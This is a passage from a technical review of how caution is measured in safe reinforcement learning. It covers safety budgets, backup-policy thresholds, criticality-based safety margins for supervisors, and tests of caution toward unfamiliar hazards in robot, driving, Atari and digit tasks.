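The guarantee becomes useless at an α of about 1.25, where it allows violations in every run, but the limit calculated from the tests hardly changes even at α = 100. That limit, 2.5%, is higher than the actual share of violations, partly because 1,000 runs are too few to establish a tighter one. With 10,000 runs, the limit for the base policy (α = 1) fell to 0.9%.

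A trade-off curve drawn from the guarantee would suggest that a 2% faster trip raises the risk from 0.9% to 10%. The tests suggest that a 14% faster trip adds little risk. Both curves are correct. They differ because the guarantee covers the worst case for any policy within the limit, while the tests covered only the policies that Cloete and colleagues trained.

How the task policy is trained also matters. When it was first trained without regard for the hazard and the limit was applied only afterward, successful runs at α = 100 took 11.3 steps on average, but the robot's average path crossed the hazard and violations rose substantially. The average length excludes failed runs, so this policy would look better if judged by length alone.

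### Handing control to a backup policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues, 2024) varied caution by changing a risk threshold. A task policy moves a simulated robot arm to one random target after another, while a backup policy has learned only to avoid collisions. Before each move, a network estimates the probability of a collision within about two seconds if the arm makes the proposed move and the backup policy then takes over. If the estimate is above the threshold, the backup policy takes over immediately.

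Kiemel and colleagues tested the arm in three settings: two objects orbiting it in a fixed pattern, balls thrown at it from random directions, and a person reaching for random points nearby. In each setting they compared two thresholds, which they chose so that the backup policy made a given share of the moves at the start of training. The results below use the risk network that forecasts the obstacles' next positions. The last column is the product of the two before it.

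| Setting | Backup share at start | Targets per second | Average time until collision | Targets per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbiting objects | 14.0% | 0.94 | 887 s | 834 |
| Orbiting objects | 16.5% | 0.90 | 1,647 s | 1,482 |
| Thrown balls | 15.0% | 0.71 | 69 s | 49 |
| Thrown balls | 30.0% | 0.51 | 83 s | 42 |
| Person | 6.5% | 0.70 | 114 s | 80 |
| Person | 7.5% | 0.63 | 139 s | 88 |

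With orbiting objects, the stricter threshold nearly doubles the time until a collision and slows the arm by only 4%. With thrown balls, it lengthens that time by 20% but slows the arm by 28%, so the arm has more collisions per target reached. A factory facing thrown balls would therefore have more collisions under the stricter threshold if it needed to reach a fixed number of targets, but fewer if it ran the arm for a fixed number of hours.

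Caution has limited benefit in the ball task because no position is permanently safe. The backup policy on its own collides after an average of 85 seconds, and with the stricter threshold the arm already lasts 83 seconds. Giving the backup policy more control would slow the arm further and probably not make it much safer. Only a more skilful backup policy would let the arm last much longer.

A stricter threshold improves safety less when the risk estimate is worse. A different risk network, which scores the proposed move without forecasting the obstacles' motion, was worse at identifying dangerous moves. With this network and orbiting objects, the stricter threshold reduced the speed from 1.01 to 0.93 targets per second but raised the time until a collision only from 423 to 428 seconds.

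### Racing with a budget the car doesn't meet

Training can fail to meet a safety budget. In *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), a simulated race car in Safety Gymnasium incurs a cost of 1 for each step in which it touches a barrier. The budget is a total cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode. The table gives results after a million training steps on the hardest track, which has eight concrete barricades.

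| Method | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 1.3 | 269.2 |
| PPOLag | 0.7 | 55.8 |
| PPOLag with image-based reward | 63.8 | 40.7 |
| The same, plus an early-warning term in the price | 63.8 | 40.2 |
| The same, plus a confidence weight | 31.8 | 22.5 |

PPOLag earned about half of PPO's already very low return, and its cost was still more than twice its budget. In CRAX, the same method nearly always stayed within budget, but it trained for 500 times as many steps. A lower budget makes the penalty for cost grow faster, but it doesn't help a car learn to race without hitting anything. Trade-off curves should show each policy's measured cost, because a policy trained with a budget of 25 may have an actual cost of 56.

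Tetteh and Fleming argue that the ordinary price reacts too late for racing, since it rises only after collisions have used up the budget. They use CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. If the camera image resembles a description of an imminent crash, the danger score goes up. The price then changes by

η₁(J_C − d) + η₂(average danger score − τ)

where τ is a threshold. This term alone reduced the cost only from 40.7 to 40.2, far less than the variation between seeds. Adding a weight for how confident CLIP is brought the average cost below the budget, and four of five training runs met it.

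The high returns may come largely from a training bonus. CLIP also adds up to 0.1 per step when an image matches a description of good driving. An image with no similarity to the description still earns half of that bonus, or 50 points over 1,000 steps. If the published return includes the bonus, a car could earn most of the 63.8 points without making any progress. Two results suggest that the return does include it. The two versions without the confidence weight earned about 64 on every track, with or without obstacles, and the return fell by half when that weight reduced the bonus. A trade-off curve should use the task reward without any training bonus.

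A separate driving test gives better evidence that the method reduces danger. On 100 new runs in medium-density traffic, the share of runs whose cost exceeded four times the budget fell from 41% to 26%. The method did not bring the same improvement in the easy and hard versions of the test.

### Critics that see too much danger

A policy can also end up well below its budget and give up reward unnecessarily. One possible cause is a safety critic that overestimates the future cost of actions, so the policy avoids some safe ones. Leng and colleagues' driving method overestimates this cost by design, which may explain some of its frozen runs.

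A policy that leaves much of its safety budget unused may be too cautious. Tomilin and colleagues tested SACLag, which adds a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier to SAC. With a budget of 25, its cost was 5.4 on the Goal task and 0.4 on a speed-limited walking task, and it earned less reward than PPOLag on both. The multiplier should fall until the robot either uses its budget or gains nothing from taking more risk. Either the critic overestimated the danger or the multiplier and policy adjusted too slowly, but the published costs don't show which.

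Starting from a policy trained without constraints sometimes helps. On the hardest version of a walking task with hazard zones along the path, Tomilin and colleagues found that safe methods trained from scratch were too conservative, while those that started from an unconstrained policy made better use of the safety budget. On a reaching task, all but one of the methods exceeded the budget when started this way.

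Tests of SafeQIL show that a policy can be far too pessimistic and still score well on the trade-off ratio. SafeQIL deliberately keeps its value estimates low in unfamiliar states and balances this by learning directly from the values of the recorded actions. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed this balancing part on the Goal task, cost fell from 34.22 to 8.41, but reward fell from 5.27 to −3.71. They describe the result as a collapse into pure risk aversion. Yet this policy's trade-off ratio is 0.73, almost twice the complete method's 0.38. Of the six versions they tested with one part removed, five have a higher ratio than the complete method.

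## Counting how many random actions a policy can survive

A safety budget works only if the designer has specified in the simulator which steps are unsafe. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023) proposed a measure that doesn't need this information: the number of random actions an agent could take from a given moment before losing too much reward. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) defined the measure formally and tested it in more detail. The measure is meant as a warning signal for people who supervise several drones or self-driving trucks at once and need to know which one to watch.

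### Expected loss and the safety margin

Suppose an agent follows its policy from time t to the end of the episode and earns some discounted total reward R. In a second version of the same episode, random actions replace the policy's choices for n steps, and then the policy takes over again. True criticality is the difference between the two expected rewards:

c(t, n) = E[R with the policy throughout] − E[R with n random actions first]

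The safety margin at tolerance ζ is the largest n for which c(t, n′) ≤ ζ for every n′ from 0 to n. If the expected losses are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.4 for one, two and three random actions, the margin is 2 at ζ = 1 and 1 at ζ = 0.5. Even if the expected loss for four random actions were 0.9, the margin at ζ = 1 would still be 2, because the expected loss for three exceeds the tolerance.

A random action isn't always a mistake. If there are four actions and the policy always picks the same one in a given state, a quarter of the random choices will match it on average. Of eight random actions, an average of six will therefore differ from the policy's choice, and some of those may be harmless.

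The 2023 paper defines the margin differently, as the largest number of random actions with only a 5% chance of losing more than ζ. Taken literally, the two definitions can give different margins. At ζ = 1, a 10% chance of losing 5 points is an expected loss of 0.5, which satisfies the 2024 definition but not the 2023 one. A 4% chance of losing 50 points is an expected loss of 2, which satisfies only the 2023 definition.

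In practice, both papers use the same procedure and report the same margins. The procedure estimates the expected loss in many situations and allows that loss to exceed ζ in about 5% of similar situations. The 5% is therefore not the chance of an unlucky sequence of random actions in one situation.

Grushin and colleagues also considered defining criticality as the variance of the reward under random actions, but variance can be higher in situations where random actions do less harm. Suppose there are 21 actions, and the policy's choice earns 100 points while each of the others loses 100. A random action then earns about 190 points less on average than the policy's choice, and the variance is about 1,814. If the 21 rewards are instead spread evenly from −100 to 100, the average difference is only 100 points, but the variance is about 3,667.

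### A slow measurement and a fast estimate

With four actions to choose from, there are about 18 billion billion possible sequences of 32 actions, so the expected loss has to come from a sample. Grushin and colleagues estimate it by replaying the same moment:

1. Save the state of the game at time t, let the policy play on for 459 steps, and record the discounted reward.
2. Reload the state, take n random actions, return control to the policy, and record the reward over the same 459 steps.
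3. Repeat step 2 at least ten times, until the average is within 0.2 of the true value with 95% confidence. Subtract it from the reward in step 1.

The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward 459 steps away counts for only 1% of its value. If the environment is random, step 1 needs repeating as well. The method fails if the environment is random and the evaluator can't restore a saved state, so it can't measure true criticality on a real road.

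Replaying is also too slow for a live warning, so Grushin and colleagues use a faster substitute called proxy criticality, which is the gap between the policy's highest-rated and lowest-rated actions. For an agent that learns Q values, this is the largest Q value minus the smallest. For an agent that assigns probabilities to actions, it is the difference between the logarithms of the largest and smallest probabilities. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.001, the proxy is ln(900), or about 6.8.

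A lookup table connects the proxy to true criticality. For each agent and game, Grushin and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes and picked one moment from each. They picked half of the moments at random and the other half to cover a wide range of proxy values, because high values are rare. At each moment they recorded the proxy and estimated the true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. After smoothing the data, they found the 95th percentile of true criticality for each proxy value and number of random actions.

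Suppose that at a proxy value of 3, these percentiles are 0.3, 0.7 and 1.6 for one, two and four random actions. At ζ = 1, the table gives a margin of 2. The actual margin could be 3, but the experiment didn't test three actions. Collecting the data for two games and two agents per game took about a week on a desktop computer, but looking up a margin is almost instant.

The table also works with other proxies. *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality* (Woods, Grushin and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a MuZero-style agent, which plans ahead with a learned model of its world. The paper's proxy is the reward expected under the policy minus the worst reward expected after one wrong step. The display shows the supervisor the margins for a range of tolerances, so nobody has to choose a single ζ beforehand.

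### Pong and Beamrider

Grushin and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games, with agents trained by the APE-X and A3C algorithms. In Pong, a simple table tennis game, the agents won nearly every point. In Beamrider, where the player's ship shoots at enemy ships, they reached an intermediate level. The table shows the average margins over 100 Beamrider episodes, both shortly before the agent's ship was destroyed and over all time steps.

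| Agent and tolerance | 4 steps before | 2 steps before | 1 step before | Average over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X, ζ = 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| A3C, ζ = 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 3.09 |
| APE-X, ζ = 1 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 4.72 |
| A3C, ζ = 1 | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 | 9.20 |

The margins were smaller than average just before the ship was destroyed, but they gave little advance warning. Four steps before the loss, APE-X's margins were still about average. A3C's were already well below average, but four steps last only a fraction of a second when an Atari game runs at normal speed.

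Just before a loss, the proxy value was among the highest 5% of all values in 47% of cases for A3C and 22% for APE-X, well above the 5% expected by chance. Grushin and colleagues suggest that supervising 5% of A3C's decisions could prevent almost half of its losses. However, nobody intervened in these games, so the experiment doesn't show how many losses a supervisor could still have prevented at that point. An alarm set at this level would also have missed most of each agent's losses at the last step, and it would sound about 100 times in a 2,000-step episode.

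The proxy correlates only loosely with true criticality. In Beamrider, many moments with the highest proxy values had a true criticality near zero for up to four random actions. In Pong, A3C's proxy seemed to understate the importance of situations with proxy values between 4 and 8. Because the table uses the 95th percentile, serious situations with a low proxy value reduce the margin for every moment with that value, so a poor proxy tends to make safe moments look unsafe.

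To check the percentiles, Grushin and colleagues held back 200 of the 1,000 moments. True criticality should have exceeded the predicted limit in 5% of them. Across the 24 combinations of game, agent and n, it exceeded the limit in 0% to 7%. That is good on average, but the error at any one proxy value could be larger. By the paper's rough calculation, it could be 8 to 10 percentage points, so a limit meant to hold 95% of the time might hold only about 86% of the time. The table also omits the very highest proxy values, where data were sparse.

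More random actions don't always do more harm. With APE-X in Pong, 32 random actions often did less harm than 16. Random actions could leave the agent playing badly for a while after it regained control, causing it to lose a second point. In some cases this was more likely after 16 actions than after 32. This is why the definition requires every smaller n to stay within the tolerance.

### A margin in steps

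Counting random actions measures a policy's safety margin in time instead of distance. If a policy makes ten decisions per second, a margin of 20 random actions lasts two seconds. In Pong, an agent that keeps the ball centred on its paddle can make a few mistakes without losing a point, while one that plays the ball near the paddle's edge may lose a point after a single mistake. An evaluator could compare how cautious the two agents are by averaging their margins over whole games, without defining a safe distance.

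The margin also depends on how well the policy recovers. Time to collision (TTC) assumes constant speeds, but in this test the policy regains control after the random actions and tries to recover. If two cars are the same distance from a hazard, the one that recovers better has the larger margin.

Margins are comparable only between agents with the same actions and the same number of decisions per second. A car that draws a random steering command 50 times a second will barely swerve, because most of the commands cancel out. If it draws only one a second, it could leave the road after the first. Its margin in seconds therefore depends on the control rate as well as its distance from the hazard.

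A bad policy can have a large margin by this definition. If a policy already acts uniformly at random, replacing its actions with random ones changes nothing, so its true criticality is always zero and its margin is unlimited. If a competent policy is about to make a fatal mistake, random actions can hardly do worse and may even save the agent, so true criticality is low when the agent most needs help.

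Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Comparing the random actions with the best possible policy would avoid it, but finding that policy may be intractable. They argue that the proxy usually stays high before a fatal mistake because the agent has learned from similar situations where its choice did matter. The shrinking margins in the Beamrider table are estimates based on the proxy, so they support this argument but are not evidence that the true margins shrank.

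The warning therefore depends on what the agent has learned, which can change. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents in a cliff maze with continuous movement and in a highway simulator. They found that an agent can learn which states are critical and unlearn it with further training, and that how the agent explores strongly affects this. So an evaluator should rebuild the lookup table whenever the policy changes.

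A proxy that identifies critical states for one kind of agent may also pick out the wrong states for another. *CARL* (2025), a method for training agents on multi-step tasks, identifies critical states by high entropy, meaning that the policy spreads its probability over several actions. The proxy used for A3C tends to be high in the opposite case, when the policy strongly prefers one action to another.

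### Faults that are not random

Real faults are rarely uniformly random. Woods and colleagues mention a self-driving car that misinterprets its surroundings for a few seconds, which could cause a series of errors in the same direction. Random errors partly cancel out, so testing with them can make a position look safer than it is.

Suppose a robot on a grid is two cells from an edge, and falling loses 10 points. Two random moves take it over the edge only if both are toward the edge, which has a probability of 1/16, so the expected loss is 0.63 points. With three random moves, the probability rises to 1/8 and the expected loss to 1.25 points. Ignoring lost time, the margin at ζ = 1 is two moves. But a fault that kept pushing the robot toward the edge would always make it fall within two moves.

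Grushin and colleagues considered replacing the policy's choice with its lowest-rated action instead of a random one. They rejected this because the policy's ratings may not reflect its weaknesses, so the action it rates lowest may not be the most harmful. This is a good reason not to use the ratings to pick the worst case, but it doesn't show that uniform random actions resemble real faults.

Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, avoid relying on the policy's own ratings by training a separate adversary to make a robot fail. The adversary may add only a small disturbance δ to each action. Their measure, SCRIM, is the increase in estimated failure from the worst disturbance found:

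criticality = failure score of (action + δ) − failure score of the action alone

In a task where a robot arm hammers in a nail, SCRIM is highest just before the gripper closes, as it lines up with the hammer's handle. A small error at that point can ruin the grasp. Measures based on how much value varies across all possible actions missed this phase.

One of those measures subtracts the average value of all actions from the value of the best one. If the values are accurate and the policy picks the best action, the difference equals true criticality for one random action. Ciftci and colleagues compared the measures by using them to give critical moments more weight when training robots to copy demonstrations. The average success rate on four simulated tasks was 61.5% with SCRIM, 46.0% with the best-minus-average measure and 48.5% with no weighting. This suggests that small, harmful errors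 are a better guide to where precision matters. However, the experiment didn't test whether SCRIM would give a supervisor better warnings, and inaccurate value estimates may have lowered the best-minus-average result.

An evaluator could test a particular fault by keeping the replay procedure and changing only the actions it inserts. For example, the car could repeat its last steering command for n steps, or act on a frozen camera image. The result would be how many steps of that fault the policy can survive.

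### Losses that are not dangers

A policy can lose reward without any danger. Suppose a car loses 100 points for a crash and 2 points for missing its exit. In one situation, a few random actions will certainly make it miss the exit. In another, they cause a crash 2% of the time. The expected loss is 2 points in both situations, so they have the same criticality.

Grushin and colleagues use reward because the user already understands its units. In Pong, a loss of 1 is one point, and in freight transport a loss might be a delay or damaged cargo. They let the user choose ζ, but no value of ζ separates the missed exit from the possible crash. The evaluator doesn't have to name a hazard, but the measure can't detect one unless the designer included its harm in the reward.

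Discounting weakens the signal further. At a discount factor of 0.99, a crash 100 steps after the random actions counts for 37% of its full penalty. Grushin and colleagues keep the discount because they consider it unfair to judge an agent that learned to maximise discounted reward by a different total. That is a good reason when measuring how well the agent pursues its objective, but a late crash does as much damage as an early one.

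To measure caution, the evaluator could run the same replays and record crashes instead of reward. The margin would be the largest number of random actions that raises the probability of a crash by no more than, say, one percentage point. In the example above, the missed exit would no longer count, but the 2% chance of a crash would exceed the limit.

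## Caution toward hazards the policy has not met in training

Every measure so far requires somebody to have already identified the hazard, or at least counted its harm in the reward. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain* (2020), for example, defines caution by how a policy divides its time among states. One of its measures is the time spent in danger areas that the designer has listed, but real roads also contain dangers that nobody listed.

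The distance a policy keeps from a hazard it met in training is weak evidence of how it will respond to a new one. Suppose a simulated car loses points whenever it comes within 20 metres of a pedestrian, and learns to keep that distance. An evaluator can't tell from this whether the car will also brake for a fallen tree, which never appeared in training. It may brake because its network responds to the tree much as it does to a pedestrian, or drive straight on because its network responds to the tree as it does to a shadow.

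### What a test needs

A test of caution toward the unfamiliar needs an object or situation absent from training, an action that counts as cautious, and a penalty for taking that action needlessly. Without the penalty, an agent that always acted cautiously would get a perfect score.

*Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) shows how an expert's choice of carefulness can reveal the loss it expects from a random move. In the paper's grid world, which has a cliff along one side, the agent chooses a direction and a level of carefulness c. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 1 − 2^(−c) and in a random direction otherwise, and it loses points in proportion to c. Suppose each level deducts 1 point and an expert chooses level 5. Going from level 4 to level 5 cuts the chance of a random move by 1/32, so the expert must expect a random move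 to lose at least 32 points. Level 6 would cut the chance by only another 1/64, and the expert did not choose it, so the expected loss is at most 64 points.

Hanslope and Aitchison used this signal to infer from experts' behaviour how bad it is to fall off a cliff in a grid. A standard method without the signal located the cliff from 10,000 runs but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. With the signal, 100 runs were enough to show how severe it was. The cliff is a known hazard, but an evaluator could put an unfamiliar object in the same grid and record how careful a policy chooses to be beside it.

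### Four tasks with something new in them

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) presents a sequence of tasks in which the cautious action becomes harder to identify. A 2025 journal version uses the same basic method, but the figures below come from the 2021 version.

| Task | New in the test | Cautious behaviour | What needless caution loses |
|---|---|---|---|
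| Name a handwritten digit or ask for help | Clothing and letters | Asking for help | 0.75 points |
| Name a digit, with higher stakes for higher digits | Clothing and letters | Answering with a low digit | The reward for the right digit |
| The same, with help sometimes available | Clothing and letters | Asking if help is available, otherwise answering with a low digit | Most or all of the reward for the right digit |
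| Drive along a road | Obstacles on the road | Driving slowly and avoiding obstacles | 1 point for each space not covered |

In the help task, the agent learns from 60,000 images of digits. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and asking for help always earns 0.25, so asking is better when the chance of a correct answer is below 25%. The agent's eleven actions are identified only by number, so it has to learn which one is safe.

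In the second task, answering with digit a earns a + 1 points if it is right and loses (a + 2)/9 if it is wrong. A 9 can earn 10 points or lose 1.22, while a 0 can earn 1 or lose 0.22. If the agent is guessing, with a one in ten chance of being right, every digit averages −0.1 points, but a low digit puts less at stake.

The third task adds a signal showing whether help is available. Asking for help earns a reward of 0.05 when it is available and a penalty of 1.22 when it isn't, which equals the largest penalty for a wrong answer.

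### From disagreement to a cautious policy

An ordinary agent fails the help task because it extrapolates from the digits it was trained on. Its network still predicts a reward for naming each of the ten digits when the picture shows a boot, and the agent names a digit if any of those predictions exceeds 0.25. With a single network, the agent asked for help on fewer than 2% of the clothing images.

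Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 networks on the same digits, each with different starting weights and a different order of images, and used the disagreement among their reward predictions to estimate uncertainty. The predictions agree for digits because all the networks have learned them, and for the help action because its reward never varied. They differ for the boot because nothing in the training data determines the reward for labelling it a 2.

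The method that turns it into a policy, k-of-N counterfactual regret minimisation, repeats three steps:

1. Draw N networks at random and calculate what the current policy would earn if each network's predictions were correct.
2. Keep the k networks under which the policy would earn least.
3. Adjust the policy to earn more under those k networks.

The policy optimizes for something close to the worst case when k = 1 and N = 20, and for the average when k = N. For large N, the method approximates CVaR at α = k/N, the measure that Kamran and colleagues used at junctions. Outcomes in their work varied because of chance events in traffic, whereas here they vary because the reward is uncertain. In the help task, the same answer to the same image always earns the same amount, so guarding only against chance would make a policy no more cautious than an ordinary one.

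Suppose three networks predict these rewards for a picture of a boot.

| | Answer "2" | Answer "7" | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Network B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Network C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

An agent that maximizes its average reward across the networks answers "2", while one that maximizes its reward under the worst network asks for help, because under network C no mixture of the two answers earns more than 0.1.

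The next table shows how often the agents asked for help. The most robust policy used k = 1 and N = 20.

| Policy | Clothing | Letters | Familiar digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | Under 2% | About 1% | Almost never |
| Most robust, one policy for all images | 29% | 6% | Almost never |
| Most robust, a separate policy for each image | 89% | 68% | 2% |

The last two rows differ because of how the method selects the worst network. When it prepares one policy for all 10,000 clothing images, it selects a network by the total predicted reward over the whole set. A network that predicts low rewards for one boot may predict high rewards for the next, so the disagreements partly cancel, which can't happen with a single image.

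The letters also show that novelty is a matter of degree. When the most robust policy named a digit instead of asking, the letter was usually one that looks like a digit, such as O or S. Mohammedalamen and colleagues set no true rewards for the new images, so the experiment doesn't settle whether reading an O as a zero is a mistake.

In the second task, the most robust policies answered with lower digits on clothing than the ordinary policies did. In the third, when help was available, they asked for it much more often than the ordinary policies did. When it wasn't available, they never asked for it, and answered with low digits instead. They had therefore learned to choose the cautious action only when it was safe.

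An agent has to learn that an option is safe before it can rely on it. In another version of the help task, Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and varied the amount of training data. Preparing for worse cases made the policy more cautious when the networks were trained on 10% of the digits, but not when they were trained on 1%. With so little data, the networks had not yet learned that asking for help gives a steady reward.

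### Driving past obstacles in an unfamiliar place

The driving task has a two-lane road with a ditch on either side. The car sees two rows ahead and can travel up to three spaces per step, so at full speed it can move beyond the rows it sees. At each step it can accelerate, brake, hold its speed or change lanes. It earns 1 point for each space it moves forward, loses 2 points for each space of ditch, and loses points equal to twice its speed for driving over an obstacle.

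In training, obstacles appear only in the ditches, but in the test they can also appear on the road. The training data fit equally well with obstacles being harmful everywhere or only in a ditch. Driving over an obstacle on the road at full speed would lose 3 points overall if obstacles are harmful everywhere, and earn 3 if they are harmful only in a ditch. At a speed of one, the loss or gain would be 1 point.

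Policies that relied on the average prediction almost always drove at full speed, since driving fast on the road had always earned reward in training. The more robust policies drove more slowly, hit obstacles less often, and hit them at lower speeds.

A lower average speed doesn't show where a car slowed down. An evaluator could compare the car's speed on the test road with its speed on the training road, where obstacles never leave the ditches and driving as slowly would gain nothing. This is a better control than comparing its speed with and without an obstacle in view, because slowing on an apparently clear road may also be sensible if the car can't see far enough to stop.

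The new obstacles were also not a complete surprise, because the program calculated each policy for the new road using the exact probabilities of where obstacles would appear. Only the harm they would do was uncertain. Mohammedalamen and colleagues acknowledge that most practical uses would require relaxing the assumption that these probabilities are known exactly.

They also prove that the method approaches the best robust policy as the number of rounds grows, but the bound is too loose to guarantee anything for the 100 rounds they ran. With five actions and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound on the policy's shortfall is at least 45 times the largest possible reward, yet two policies can differ by at most twice that reward. The evidence for the method therefore comes from the experiments, in which earnings levelled off quickly.

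### Practising with many cars before driving a new one

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that doesn't know how an altered car, body or object will behave. In the main version of the method, the agent has already learned from labelled examples what a catastrophe is. The paper gives the example of a person driving a rental car for the first time, who goes slowly and takes wide turns until the car feels familiar.

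The agent first practises in varied simulations where catastrophes do no lasting harm. It then has a few episodes to adapt to a new setting, where a catastrophe ends the episode.

| Task | Range in practice | Hardest new setting | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Pole length 0.4 to 0.8 | 2.5 | The pole falls below the cart, or the cart leaves the rail |
| Running with a disabled joint | Various joints | Front foot | The head touches the floor |
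| Turning right at a corner | Car width 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.2 | The car touches the edge of the road |
| Rotating two balls in a robot hand | Ball size 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.029 | A ball drops |

During training, a small group of networks learns to predict the outcome of each action. Because the simulations differ in ways the agent can't observe, the networks learn to predict a range of possible outcomes. To choose an action, the agent generates many sequences of actions, predicts a range of outcomes for each, takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

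An ordinary planner scores a sequence by its average predicted reward. Zhang and colleagues tried two cautious scores. One averages only the worst half of the predicted rewards. The other subtracts a penalty for predicted catastrophes:

score = average reward − λ × Σ (share of networks that predict a catastrophe at each step)

A network counts toward that share if its predicted probability of a catastrophe is above a threshold β, normally 0.5. The weight λ is so large that one network exceeding β at a single step deducts at least 10,000 points, while completing the turn earns a bonus of 100. The penalty is therefore close to a ban, and β largely determines how cautious the agent is.

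Zhang and colleagues measured catastrophes during adaptation and the highest reward reached so far, averaged over ten random seeds. With the front foot disabled, the version that penalised catastrophes reached a reward of about 1,400 and had the fewest catastrophes. The same planner without caution reached nearly 1,200, and the version that averaged the worst rewards reached 750. With the widest car, only the version that penalised catastrophes completed the turn, while the others hit the edge in nearly every round. In the hand task, the version that penalised catastrophes dropped the balls less often than the planner without caution at all six sizes.

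The highest reward so far can never fall, so it does not show any failures that follow a good episode. A catastrophe count can also miss an improvement. For example, with the longest poles, nearly every method failed in every episode, but the cautious agents kept the pole up for longer.

The clearest evidence of caution comes from a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, who used identical networks and changed only the planner's score. In a car wider than any used in training, the ordinary planner clipped the corner, while the cautious planner drove more slowly, took a wider turn and cleared it. In the pole task, though, the cautious planner kept the pole more upright by using much more of the rail, which reduced the risk of the pole falling but increased the risk of reaching the end of the rail.

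### Counting needless hesitation

Zhang and colleagues also made their agent too cautious by lowering the threshold β to 0.25. The car often did not turn at all, and it sometimes hit other edges of the road that it had not met in training. With β at 0.75, the agent hit the edge most often when the car was unusually wide but did best when the width was familiar. Lowering β therefore increased hesitation without reliably preventing catastrophes.

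Carelessness toward unfamiliar hazards and needless hesitation need to be measured as separate rates, because an agent can eliminate either error by always making the other. The digit tasks show how needless hesitation can grow. The next table gives results on familiar digits when the method prepared a separate policy for each image. The comparison policy, with k and N both set to 10, acts on the average prediction. It is a better baseline here than the single network, whose published figures are identical in two different experiments and may include a copying error.

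| Task | Most robust: correct, asked for help | Average prediction: correct, asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy rewards, 1% of the training digits | 87.0%, 5.8% | 96.1%, 0.3% |
| Noisy rewards, 10% | 88.8%, 9.1% | 98.7%, 0.1% |
| Noisy rewards, all digits | 96.6%, 2.5% | 99.4%, 0.0% |
| Higher stakes, help available | 84.1%, 10.4% | 99.3%, 0.1% |

In the noisy task, needless requests for help were most common with 10% of the data, the same amount at which robustness had the strongest effect on caution toward new images. Counting requests for help misses some of the loss, because in the higher-stakes task the robust policy also gave a wrong digit for 5.5% of the images, compared with 0.7% for the other policy. The robust policy may have done this because a lower digit put less at risk.

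Which policy is better depends on how often something new appears and how much harm it can do. In the original help task, the most robust policy asked for help needlessly on 2% of digits, losing about 0.015 points per digit. If naming a digit for a piece of clothing earns nothing, the policy's extra requests for help gain about 0.22 points per clothing image. If other errors are ignored, the robust policy then earns more than the single network when at least 6% of the images are clothing. If a wrong answer on clothing loses 10 points, the break-even share falls to about 0.2%.

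For a driving policy, the evaluator should record slowing, stopping and detours directly. Uddin (2026), in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes a policy that acts less randomly in fog, when something blocks its view or when its critics disagree. But a policy can act less randomly without slowing down, for example by always choosing full throttle.

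A good test of a driving policy would run the same scene with an empty road, a familiar harmless object, an unfamiliar harmless object and an unfamiliar dangerous one. Braking for the empty road or the familiar object is needless. Braking for an unfamiliar plastic bag is harder to classify, because a car that can't yet distinguish the bag from a rock may be right to slow down. The evaluator should report the rate of braking for unfamiliar harmless objects separately, and could repeat the encounter to see whether the car stops braking once it has learned that the bag is harmless.
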